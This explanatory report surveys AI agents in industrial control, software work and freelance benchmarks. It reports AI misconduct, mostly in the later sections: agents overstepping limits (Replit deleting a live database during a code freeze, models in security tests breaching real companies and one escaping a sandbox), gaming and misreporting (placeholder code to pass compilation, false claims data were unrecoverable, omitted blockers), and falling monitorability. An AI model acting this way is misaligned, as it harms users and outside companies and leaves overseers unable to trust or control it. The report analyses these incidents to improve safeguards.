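The first reason is well supported. Edwards, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Engineering and Manufacturing*, interviewed people at 28 companies and found that some of the companies keep sensitive data on networks with no outside connection, or on removable drives locked in safes. These companies can't send such data to a cloud model.

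The second claim is true of the data but leaves out the agent. An agent that can change settings is also a target, and an intruder who takes control of it can issue any command the agent can.

How much local computing saves depends on the model and the number of agents. An agent that used tokens as fast as the failing runs in Köhle and colleagues' simulated factory would cost roughly $7,800 a year to run in the cloud. That is a very small expense for a paper mill, so the saving would matter only with many agents or a much more expensive model. Schneider claims only that local computing can reduce "some of these costs".

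A plant that hosted its own model could also decide when to update it and repeat its reliability tests, an advantage of local computing that Schneider doesn't mention. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies about agents in software development. One company needed old versions of a model to remain available so that it could reproduce earlier results, which is easier when it hosts the model itself. The same company said, however, that its local models were less capable than the larger ones in the cloud.

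Schneider sells both options. Humphreys (2026), in *Hannover Messe 2026*, describes manufacturing tools that Schneider developed with Microsoft and that use Microsoft's cloud.

### Three years of monitoring at CMPC

The customer in the announcement is CMPC Chile, part of one of Latin America's largest producers of pulp, paper and packaging. It has used Schneider's Operational Technology Monitoring System (OTMS) for three years. OTMS shows specialists the condition of the control systems, servers, workstations and network switches in CMPC's mills, so they can find problems earlier and decide what to repair first.

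The new agents are built on OTMS, which Schneider Electric calls "proven", but the three years of evidence are for a monitoring system whose users make the decisions. Schneider describes the agents at CMPC as a "future introduction", and CMPC's manager says they have potential. The agents would also have a wider job than OTMS, such as working out why a pump has stopped, which is quite different from recognising a failing server.

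Schneider published no error rates or trial results for the agents. Kiến Thức's Vietnamese news report *Schneider Electric bắt tay NVIDIA phát triển AI* notes that the three companies also gave no figures for energy or cost savings. CMPC could produce some evidence without risk by testing the agents on old incidents from its three years of records.

### Aramco's gas plant: reinforcement learning in direct control

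Other suppliers have published measured results, but mostly for different kinds of software. The clearest case of AI controlling a large plant is at the oil company Aramco's natural gas plant in Fadhili, Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of control systems, reports that several "autonomous control AI agents" now run the unit that removes acid gases such as hydrogen sulphide. In such a unit, a liquid called an amine absorbs the acid gases, and steam then heats the amine to release them so that the plant can reuse it. Too little amine or steam leaves the natural gas impure, and too much wastes energy.

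Yokogawa trained these agents, which are not language models, by reinforcement learning on control moves in a simulator. The finished controller takes in measurements and outputs settings, with no text in between. It acts within limits. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* reports that Yokogawa introduced the agents one part of the unit at a time and left the existing interlocks in place.

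Yokogawa reports that amine and steam use fell by 10% to 15%, electricity use fell by about 5%, and operators intervened far less often. It called these results initial and said a detailed evaluation was continuing. It did not say how long the comparison lasted or exactly what it compared the agents with, so the size of the saving is uncertain.

It is also uncertain how the agents would handle an unusual fault. Yokogawa usually builds the simulator from two years of a plant's operating history, according to PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025). Such a simulator contains little information about conditions that didn't occur in those two years. Engineer Live writes that the agents can adapt to situations outside their training, but Yokogawa's own definition includes the qualification "to a certain extent".

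The method has a longer record elsewhere. Oil Review Middle East's *ENEOS Materials chemical plant adopts Yokogawa’s Autonomous Control AI* reports that the same algorithm controlled a distillation column in Japan for almost a year before the owner formally adopted it. Yokogawa is now making AI control part of its ordinary product line, and a version of its main control system that supports it went on sale on 19 November, according to the company's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026).

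### A refinery in Texas and a cement plant in Japan

Honeywell tested an advisory-only assistant at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, in a delayed coking unit, which heats heavy oil until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. Honeywell (2025) reports that the assistant forecast five events, on average 12 minutes before an alarm. Control Global's *Honeywell’s predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* explains that these were dips in steam pressure, and that the refinery had wanted 10 to 15 minutes' warning so operators could reduce non-essential demand.

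Control Global attributes the forecasts to machine learning. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) says the commercial version, which Honeywell released in April 2026, also uses language models to analyse plant data and advise operators. The article reports an average warning of 5 to 10 minutes across the pilots, which included Chevron as well as TotalEnergies, so some sites probably had less time than Port Arthur.

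Honeywell doesn't report how many dips the assistant missed or how many of its warnings were false. Even if it missed none, five dips are too few to show that it rarely misses one. And if the five correct forecasts came with 95 false ones, operators would soon stop reducing demand in response to its warnings.

At a cement plant in Muroran, Japan, the Swiss-Swedish automation company ABB installed a more conventional system that combines AI with model predictive control. This method uses a mathematical model of the process to predict the effects of possible adjustments, makes the best next one, then measures the result and calculates again. CemNet's *Nippon Steel plant boosts efficiency with ABB automation* reports that the plant used 2.2% less heat per tonne and needed about 80% fewer manual interventions, with the system running automatically more than 90% of the time.

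A 2.2% saving is worth having in an industry that burns so much fuel, but it is hard to measure. Suppose a plant's daily heat use per tonne normally varies by about 5%. Even with 50 days on the new system and 50 on the old, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2 percentage points. CemNet doesn't give the length of the comparison. The same difficulty would arise when Schneider's energy agent checks the effect of its own adjustments.

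The closest match to Schneider's agents is Forge Plant Cognition, which Honeywell Technologies (formerly Honeywell) announced five days later for the Dangote refinery in Nigeria. It also uses Nemotron models for its agents, together with physical models of the refinery. Honeywell estimates a benefit of more than $60 million a year, but this figure does not subtract the system's cost and is described in a footnote as "not guaranteed". Chemical Processing's *Honeywell Launches AI Platform at Dangote Refinery* describes a planned deployment.

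| Plant | Type of software | Authority | Published result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CMPC, Chile (Schneider) | Language-model agents, planned | Recommend, possibly act | None for the agents |
| Fadhili, Saudi Arabia (Yokogawa) | Reinforcement learning | Act within limits | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power |
| Port Arthur, US (Honeywell) | Machine-learning forecasts | Recommend | Five events forecast, 12 minutes ahead on average |
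| Muroran, Japan (ABB) | Model predictive control with AI | Act within limits | 2.2% less heat |
| Dangote, Nigeria (Honeywell) | Language-model agents with physical models, planned | Not specified command by command | An estimate only |

The suppliers or their customers reported all the results. None of the measured savings came from a language model that controls equipment, so a buyer can't use the figures from Fadhili or Muroran to estimate what Schneider's agents would save.

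### The case for an agent that advises

Suppliers have a better argument for language models in diagnosis. NCN Magazine's *Honeywell Unveils Commercial Launch of AI-Powered Control Room Assistant Following Successful Pilot* quotes Jim Masso, who runs Honeywell's process automation business, on the pressure to avoid unplanned downtime while experienced staff retire. Edwards and colleagues cite a forecast by Deloitte that the United States could be short of 1.9 million manufacturing engineers by 2033. (The figure probably covers manufacturing workers of all kinds, since the whole sector employs just under 13 million people.)

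In July 2026 Emerson (2026), another large automation company, introduced five agents for power and water plants. One explains why a steam turbine's start-up has stalled, and another picks out the most important alarms when hundreds go off at once. Emerson claims that the agents cut diagnosis time from hours or days to minutes. The agents only make recommendations, and operators remain in control.

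An adviser of this kind doesn't have to be very reliable to save time. Suppose an engineer needs four hours to find a fault alone. The agent suggests a cause in five minutes, and the engineer takes another 30 to check it. If the agent is right with probability p, and a wrong suggestion simply means starting from the beginning, the average time in minutes is

35 + (1 − p) × 240

An agent that is right half the time lowers the average to 155 minutes, and any agent that is right more than about 15% of the time saves time.

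This only works if checking is much quicker than finding the fault and the engineer notices when the agent is wrong, and neither is certain. Two of the practitioners Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues interviewed found it faster to write difficult code themselves than to check an agent's version line by line. But one company reported that its code-review agents had cut the time to resolve bugs from days or weeks to hours, a gain similar to the one Emerson promises.

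Emerson's newest agents, announced on 1 December (Emerson, 2026), are even further from the equipment: they help engineers with process simulations and refinery planning. If an agent makes a mistake, someone reviews the bad plan before it can affect a pump.

### How far companies have gone

Independent research suggests that most companies are still cautious about adopting agents. Edwards and colleagues found in 33 interviews that most of the companies did not use fully autonomous agents. In safety-critical work, people had to validate the AI's suggestions. The interviewees thought the best early uses were repetitive work and searching large amounts of data. A NASA engineer estimated that documents, compliance checks and reports had taken a quarter of the working time on one project.

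Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues placed their 12 companies on a scale from 0 (employees use AI tools on their own initiative) to 5 (agents monitor and repair software by themselves). Seven companies were at level 1, with AI assistants in regular use. Four were at level 2, where agents handle limited tasks such as code review, and one was at level 3, where people direct several agents together. No company was at level 4 or 5. Most interviewees were already interested in AI, so companies in general may be further behind.

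The study is about software development at industrial firms, not the operation of plants. Adoption should, if anything, be easier in software than in plants, because programs can test much of the output. *Assistance to Autonomy* (2026), a review of research on agents in software development, likewise found that companies adopt agents mainly where they can check the results, as in testing and maintenance. In requirements and design, where checks are weaker, almost all agents were still academic prototypes.

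The two interview studies differ on what holds companies back. Edwards and colleagues mostly blame data, which companies often keep in scattered systems and in formats that software can't easily read. A chief executive told them that the problem was the dataset and not the AI tools. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues agree that agents lack information, but they argue that better information would not be enough, because someone must still establish that the agent's output is acceptable. One company in a safety-regulated field had built agents that assessed risks and drew up a table of requirements. It could not use them for safety-related work because that work required documented limits on the tool's behaviour, and the agents' outputs varied too much to document any.

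Schneider's design helps with confidentiality, and connecting alarms to maintenance records should help with missing information, but neither solves the problem of approval. Participants in *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering* (2026) made a similar point about software built into machines, where certification rules assume that a system behaves the same way every time. Reinforcement learning and model predictive control have an advantage here because engineers can fix the finished controller so that the same inputs always produce the same command. That may be partly why Aramco lets such a controller run its gas unit, while most suppliers of language-model agents still leave the decision to an operator.

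## Software rewrites and freelance projects: agents in professional work

Most suppliers of industrial agents leave decisions to an operator, but some programmers have already given agents very large jobs. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. The code was Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript that developers download more than 22 million times a month. Sumner (2026) explains how he did it and lists what went wrong in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. He created Bun and works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so he has a stake in the result.

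### Porting Bun

Many of Bun's bugs involved memory. A Zig program has to release each block of memory explicitly. If a programmer forgets, memory use keeps growing, and if the program releases a block twice, it can crash. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler, which turns code into a runnable program, rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner wanted the new version to keep the old structure and behaviour, so each old file served as an exact specification for the new one. He divided the work into stages:

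1. Rules. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each Zig pattern, and Claude wrote the answers into a guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.
2. Trial. Agents translated three files to test the procedure.
3. Translation. Agents translated all 1,448 files, with about 64 of them working at once. One agent wrote each new file, two others looked for errors and a fourth applied the corrections. None of the code ran yet.
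4. Compiling. The compiler listed about 16,000 errors, and the agents divided them up and fixed them.
5. Testing. Agents ran Bun's existing tests and fixed failures until every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

Two minutes into the translation, agents were running version-control commands that hid or discarded one another's unfinished work, so Sumner banned those commands. When he asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced the faulty functions with empty placeholders. He rewrote the instructions and told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it.

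The project would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do the same work, but says the team would never have spent that year on it. The realistic alternative was to keep the old code and fix its bugs one at a time.

### What the tests caught and missed

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so the same tests could be used on both the old version and the new one in Rust. The Linux test suite had 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million individual checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. A few tests failed because the new version was better. For example, one required an error on deeply nested data, which the Rust version could read.

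The reviewing agents caught errors in code that compiled and looked plausible. In one case, Bun gave another library a block of memory to close later, then freed the block immediately. The library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. Each reviewer was another copy of Claude, but it saw only the change, not the author's reasoning. In *OperAItor*, a judge built on the same model as the agent sometimes made results worse. Bun's reviewers had the advantage that a compiler and thousands of tests checked the code after them.

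Sumner merged the code on 14 May, once every test passed, but he lists 19 regressions, features that had worked before and then broke. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the Rust version since 17 June, and Willison (2026) found its version number inside his own copy of the tool. On 8 July, Bun still offered the Rust version only as a preview, so the 19 regressions come from early use and more may appear.

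Most of them came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, Bun's "assert" check runs in every build. The Rust check that replaced it is removed from the version users receive, along with any code inside it. One such check contained the code that registered a file for live reloading, so the feature worked in developers' builds but broke for some users. If the translator misses a difference like this, reviewers probably will too, especially if they are copies of the same model.

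Another regression came from a placeholder value that nobody replaced. It cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, though presumably none of the tests did.

The new version also fixes 128 bugs that remain in the last Zig release. When Sumner built the same small project 2,000 times in a row, the old version ended up using 6.7 gigabytes of memory and the new one 0.6. On this evidence the port looks like a success, though Sumner can count only the regressions someone has found.

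### More code and more finished software

Most programming, unlike a rewrite, has no clear end point, so it is harder to tell whether agents increase the amount of finished work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year. Output meant the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes, and merging adds them to the main program.

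He and colleagues studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Part of that rise happened across the whole company, and their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level. They think these methods understate a gain that grows with months of practice.

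The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones did not rise, which is some evidence that quality held up. But this measure misses faults that nobody noticed or that someone fixed without undoing the original change. The gain was 44% in projects started since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where it could have been due to chance. A plant with an old control program might therefore gain less than the company average.

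Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. For developers who used autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together, output changed as follows:

| Measure | Output with AI, compared with none |
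| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The two studies agree more than their headlines suggest. Both found many more pull requests, but He and colleagues did not count releases, which in the second study rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing and deciding what to ship. They estimate that code and human work substitute for each other poorly, with an elasticity of 0.25. For a single stage in which both matter equally, that gives

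output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human work both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling only the code raises output to 1.21, and unlimited code raises it only to 1.26. Doubling both raises it to 2. The real production chain has several stages with different weights, but the example shows how a very large increase in code can produce a small increase in software.

The gap may have other causes. One release can contain many more changes than before, so counting releases may understate progress. Quartz (2026) points out that code may ship weeks or months after someone writes it, and that the study leaves out companies' internal software. Some pull requests are also never merged into the program. Microsoft reports that its coding agent opened 878 pull requests in one important project over ten months, and engineers merged 535, or 61%.

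Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. A company that pays for agents should probably judge them by a measure that is closer to customer use than pull requests are.

### Freelance projects without tests

A test suite can't check a logo or a floor plan, so a person has to look at it. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from such work. They asked experienced freelancers on Upwork to sell them past projects, each with the brief, the input files and the finished product. After adding some projects from other sources and removing unsuitable ones, they had 240, including 3D models, animations, architecture and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional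 11.5 hours and cost $200.

Three people compared each AI product with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The researchers had first tried detailed checklists, but a design could meet every item and still look amateurish.

Judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but high agreement was easy to reach because nearly all the AI work was bad. Two judges who each accepted 4% of products at random would still agree 92% of the time (0.96² + 0.04²). Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work improves.

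In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six of 240. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Better models account for only part of this very fast rise, because by then the testers were also giving agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised each draft. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a newer model with better coding, reasoning and vision, so the best score has probably risen since.

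Mazeika and colleagues recorded why judges rejected the 2025 products. A product could have several faults:

| Fault | Share of AI products |
| --- | --- |
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistent parts | 14.8% |

One agent delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes, and a house looked different from one view to the next. A client would notice these failures at a glance, but some newer ones are harder to spot. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was malformed. Maintenance agents in AssetOpsBench caused a similar problem when they overstated what they had completed.

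Automatic judges tend to miss this kind of fault. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it was better suited to comparing agents than to deciding whether to accept their work, as was AssetOpsBench's grader.

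Agents also did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer, so a manager can't safely assume that an agent will complete a short job. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe a short piece of music.

The index also leaves out work that involves talking with a client or being part of a team. An agent that scored 100% might still be poor at finding out what a client wants.

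### What software has that a plant lacks

Bun's agents had an exact specification and thousands of tests before they wrote a line. Other work offers much less:

| | Bun port | Freelance design | Running plant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What defines a correct result | The old program and its tests | A brief and the client's taste | Limits and procedures, often no known answer for a new fault |
| When a mistake shows up | Within minutes or hours, if a test covers it | When the client looks closely | Sometimes only after damage |
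| How to undo it | Restore an earlier version | Redo the work, if there is time | Often impossible |
| Where to try it first | A preview version | A draft | A simulator, or advice to an operator |

The agents' clumsy start was tolerable because version history kept the original code safe, whatever they did to their copies. But version history protects only what it records, and agents have also deleted live company data.

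Moving an old control program to a new controller would be the plant task most like the Bun port. Engineers could feed both programs the same recorded sensor readings and compare every command before connecting the new one to equipment. They should run the exact version they intend to install, because Bun's check was missing only from the version for users. They would also need to include unusual inputs, such as the readings that follow a pump failure.

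Diagnosing new faults in a running plant is closer to a freelance project than to a software rewrite. An experienced person can recognise a good diagnosis, but needs time to assess it.

### When output outgrows reviewers' time

Sumner's final change added just over a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours to read it, roughly a working year. He read a lot of it, and otherwise checked whether the reviewing agents were finding real differences and following the guide. This was a reasonable use of his time, but he relied on the tests to catch what he and the agents missed.

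At the company that He and colleagues studied, the total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, these figures imply roughly:

| Review by a person | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
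| --- | --- | --- |
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People therefore commented on more changes than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. Automatic reviewers covered 84% of pull requests by the end. An approval without comment can follow a careful reading, so not every change in the middle row was neglected. Reviewers also took about 20% longer over AI-written changes than over others of the same size. But the median reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. This suggests that careful attention did not grow with the workload.

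Public AI projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents came into use, so AI can't explain the whole difference.

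When reviewers can't read every change, it matters which ones they choose. Suppose that agents produce 1,000 changes a month, of which 10 contain a serious fault, and reviewers can read 200 carefully. If they choose at random, they will see about two of the faults. If they choose the 200 that look riskiest, and these include eight of the faults, they will see four times as many. It is still worth reading a small random sample of the rest to estimate how many faults the sorting misses.

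He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may go through without a person's approval. Plants have even more reason to do this, because a reactor without cooling water can't wait a week for a reviewer the way a pull request can. If operators must approve an agent's commands within minutes, there must be few enough requests for them to check each one against the equipment.

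## Deleted data and breached companies: agents that harmed live systems

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database before anyone could review the command. The user, Jason Lemkin, had told it not to change anything. Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out the agent, which builds and runs software from requests in plain English.

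### The Replit deletion

Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes a running program. These rules were only text in the model's input, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data.

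Lemkin then published screenshots in which the agent described a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked" (SFist, 2025). These replies are poor evidence of the cause, because a language model asked to explain an action writes a plausible explanation that may not match the process that produced the action. Lemkin also alleged that the agent had made up reports and user data.

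The agent falsely told Lemkin that nobody could recover the database. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that restores a project, including its database, to an earlier state. Jack Vanlightly, who writes about software systems, recounts that Lemkin tried the rollback despite the agent's advice and got his data back. (California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reported that no rollback was possible, but also quoted Replit's chief executive as saying that the company had backups.) If Lemkin had trusted the agent, he might have spent weeks rebuilding the data.

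Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. He wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database. Software companies normally keep a development copy, where mistakes do little harm, separate from the production system that customers use, but the agent could reach both. Masad announced that Replit would separate the two databases automatically and add a mode in which the agent could only plan.

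### The Kiro outage

The second case is less well documented. In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a 13-hour outage of a tool that shows customers how much they are spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four unnamed sources, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro fix a problem without supervision. Kiro reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the software and settings the service ran on, according to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*.

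Amazon replied that user error, not AI, was the cause, because an engineer had been working with a misconfigured role, a set of permissions that allowed more than it should have. It stressed that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. According to The Decoder, Amazon told reporters that AI's involvement was a coincidence and that it had no evidence that mistakes were more frequent with AI tools.

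These accounts are compatible. The role may have been too broad, and Kiro may also have chosen a drastic repair that a careful engineer would have avoided. Amazon's internal review could show how much each contributed, but TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the company never made it public. Outsiders therefore don't know exactly what the engineer told Kiro to do, what Kiro reported or how the service came back.

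Amazon has since required peer review for production access. The Stack noted that the company did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for an agent.

### Security tests that reached real companies

Anthropic published a much fuller record of the next group of incidents. All happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. AI developers use these exercises to measure how much harm a model could do if misused, so they switch off some of the usual safeguards.

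The instructions stated that the model had no internet access. But Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the setup, and the connection was open. The instructions also failed to list which systems the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic describes four incidents, covering seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each:

| Model | How it reached outside systems | How its reasoning described them | How the run ended |
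| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | It had accidentally cut off its own target, and its attempts to quit failed | Part of the exercise | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company had nearly the same name as the fictional one | A real company, but part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a harmful software package in a public repository | A simulated internet | The session timed out |
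| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | A replica of the internet, and later a real company | It stopped by itself |

Opus 4.7 downloaded user records from the real company and deleted an account. The repository removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. One of them belonged to a security company and exposed login details that Mythos 5 used to enter the company's live database.

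Meta and Google had similar cases. Gold reports in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that Meta's Muse Spark exploited a security weakness at another company, and that Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May 2026, again in a test by Irregular.

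Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) explains that an OpenAI agent found a way onto the internet through a previously unknown vulnerability, rather than through a connection someone had left open. OpenAI's models then reached the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

### How the models treated evidence that the targets were real

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. The company reasoned that the models had been misinformed and so mistook real systems for simulated ones. In September it revised this view, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model wrote.

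Several experiments led to the change. In one, Anthropic's researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during its run, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems, while Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only about 1% that way during the run. The model could recognise the evidence but rarely did so during the task.

The researchers also replayed the run from the point at which Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, after adding stronger signs that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. It abandoned the original route every time only when the replay included an unmistakable statement that the target was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it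 looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Reminding the model of its permitted scope worked well, but the effect faded quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its input, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Something similar may have happened to Lemkin's code freeze, although that is a guess. An operator who tells an agent in the morning not to touch pump B shouldn't rely on that instruction in the afternoon.

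Opus 4.7's mistake was about permission. When the researchers interrupted it with questions, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorised to enter the system. When they asked who had authorised it, it always acknowledged that it had no authorisation. Adding a notice that access was forbidden cut the share of replays in which it touched the real system from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit message from the operator cut it to zero.

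The internal research model stopped once it recognised a real company, but when the researchers replayed that moment many times, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. Google says that Gemini stopped in all three of its incidents once it recognised that the companies were real, and doesn't consider Gemini's behaviour misaligned, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. This is encouraging, but Google would have to replay the incidents to find out whether Gemini stops reliably.

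Anthropic was assessing its own models, so an outside check would be valuable. According to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, METR agreed to investigate for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff.

### Access failures or model failures

Many security specialists see little new in these incidents. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, Ross McKerchar argues that the outcome still depends on long-established security fundamentals. Jake Moore of the security company ESET told ITPro, in *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests*, that the design was at fault, because models reach the outside world only when people give them access or tools. Amazon took a similar view in its answer about Kiro.

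They are right that better access control would have prevented most of the harm. If Replit's agent had been unable to reach the production database, it could not have deleted the data, even when it disobeyed instructions. Anthropic likewise believes its incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments.

Models with the same access can still behave differently. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that models could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The gap between the models is too large to ignore, even though these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The software running the test was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the models were right when they concluded that the surroundings were fake.

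The behaviour also appeared outside security work. In some simulated software and data-engineering tasks, an agent could finish only by probing or breaking the limits of its test environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross those limits in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

Part of the difference may come from a training choice by Anthropic. It trained one version of Mythos 5 partly on impossible tasks and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Employees found a version trained without these tasks much more usable, and Anthropic released that one. It now considers this choice a mistake. Plants could make the same mistake when choosing an agent, because one that never gives up tends to do well in a short trial.

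Amazon's comparison with ordinary tools also leaves out how much work agents do. Suppose an engineer and an agent each choose a destructive command by mistake in 1 of every 10,000 tasks. An engineer who completes 1,000 tasks a year would make this mistake about once a decade, while an agent that completes 50,000 would make it about five times a year. The same excess permission is therefore much more dangerous when an agent has it.

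OpenAI's case is the least like an ordinary access failure, because its test environment was supposed to be sealed and the agent found a hole nobody knew about. How well a barrier holds depends partly on how hard the model tries to get past it, so access control can't be assessed entirely separately from model behaviour.

### Reports that leave out the obstacle

In 2025, an agent falsely claimed that Lemkin's data were gone. Inaccurate reports remain a problem in newer models. In November 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception".

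An omission of this kind is easy to overlook. Suppose an operator asks an agent whether pump B is fit to run, and the maintenance file is missing. If the agent checks everything else and reports only that it found no problems, the report contains nothing false, but the operator may try to start a disassembled pump.

OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduced the omissions, according to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A company that builds its own plant agent on the same model, rather than using Codex, would have to write and test its own instructions, for example by hiding a file and reading the agent's report.

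Asking the agent directly is not reliable either. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read. Models' written reasoning is also becoming less useful for oversight. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI found a substantial drop in how well people and software can monitor it.

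### Safeguards for each cause

| Cause | Where it appeared | Main safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excess permission | Replit, Kiro | Least privilege, with separate backups |
| Wrong belief about the surroundings | Anthropic's security tests | Verified isolation and an explicit scope |
| Pursuit of the task past a warning | Replit, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 | Enforced approval and a way to quit |
| Inaccurate reporting | Replit, GPT-6.2 | Independent logs |

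Least privilege means giving an account only the permissions its job requires. An agent that diagnoses pump alarms needs to read trends and maintenance records, and perhaps start pump B. It doesn't need to delete records or edit the control program. The database or controller enforces these limits, so they hold even when the model doesn't follow its instructions.

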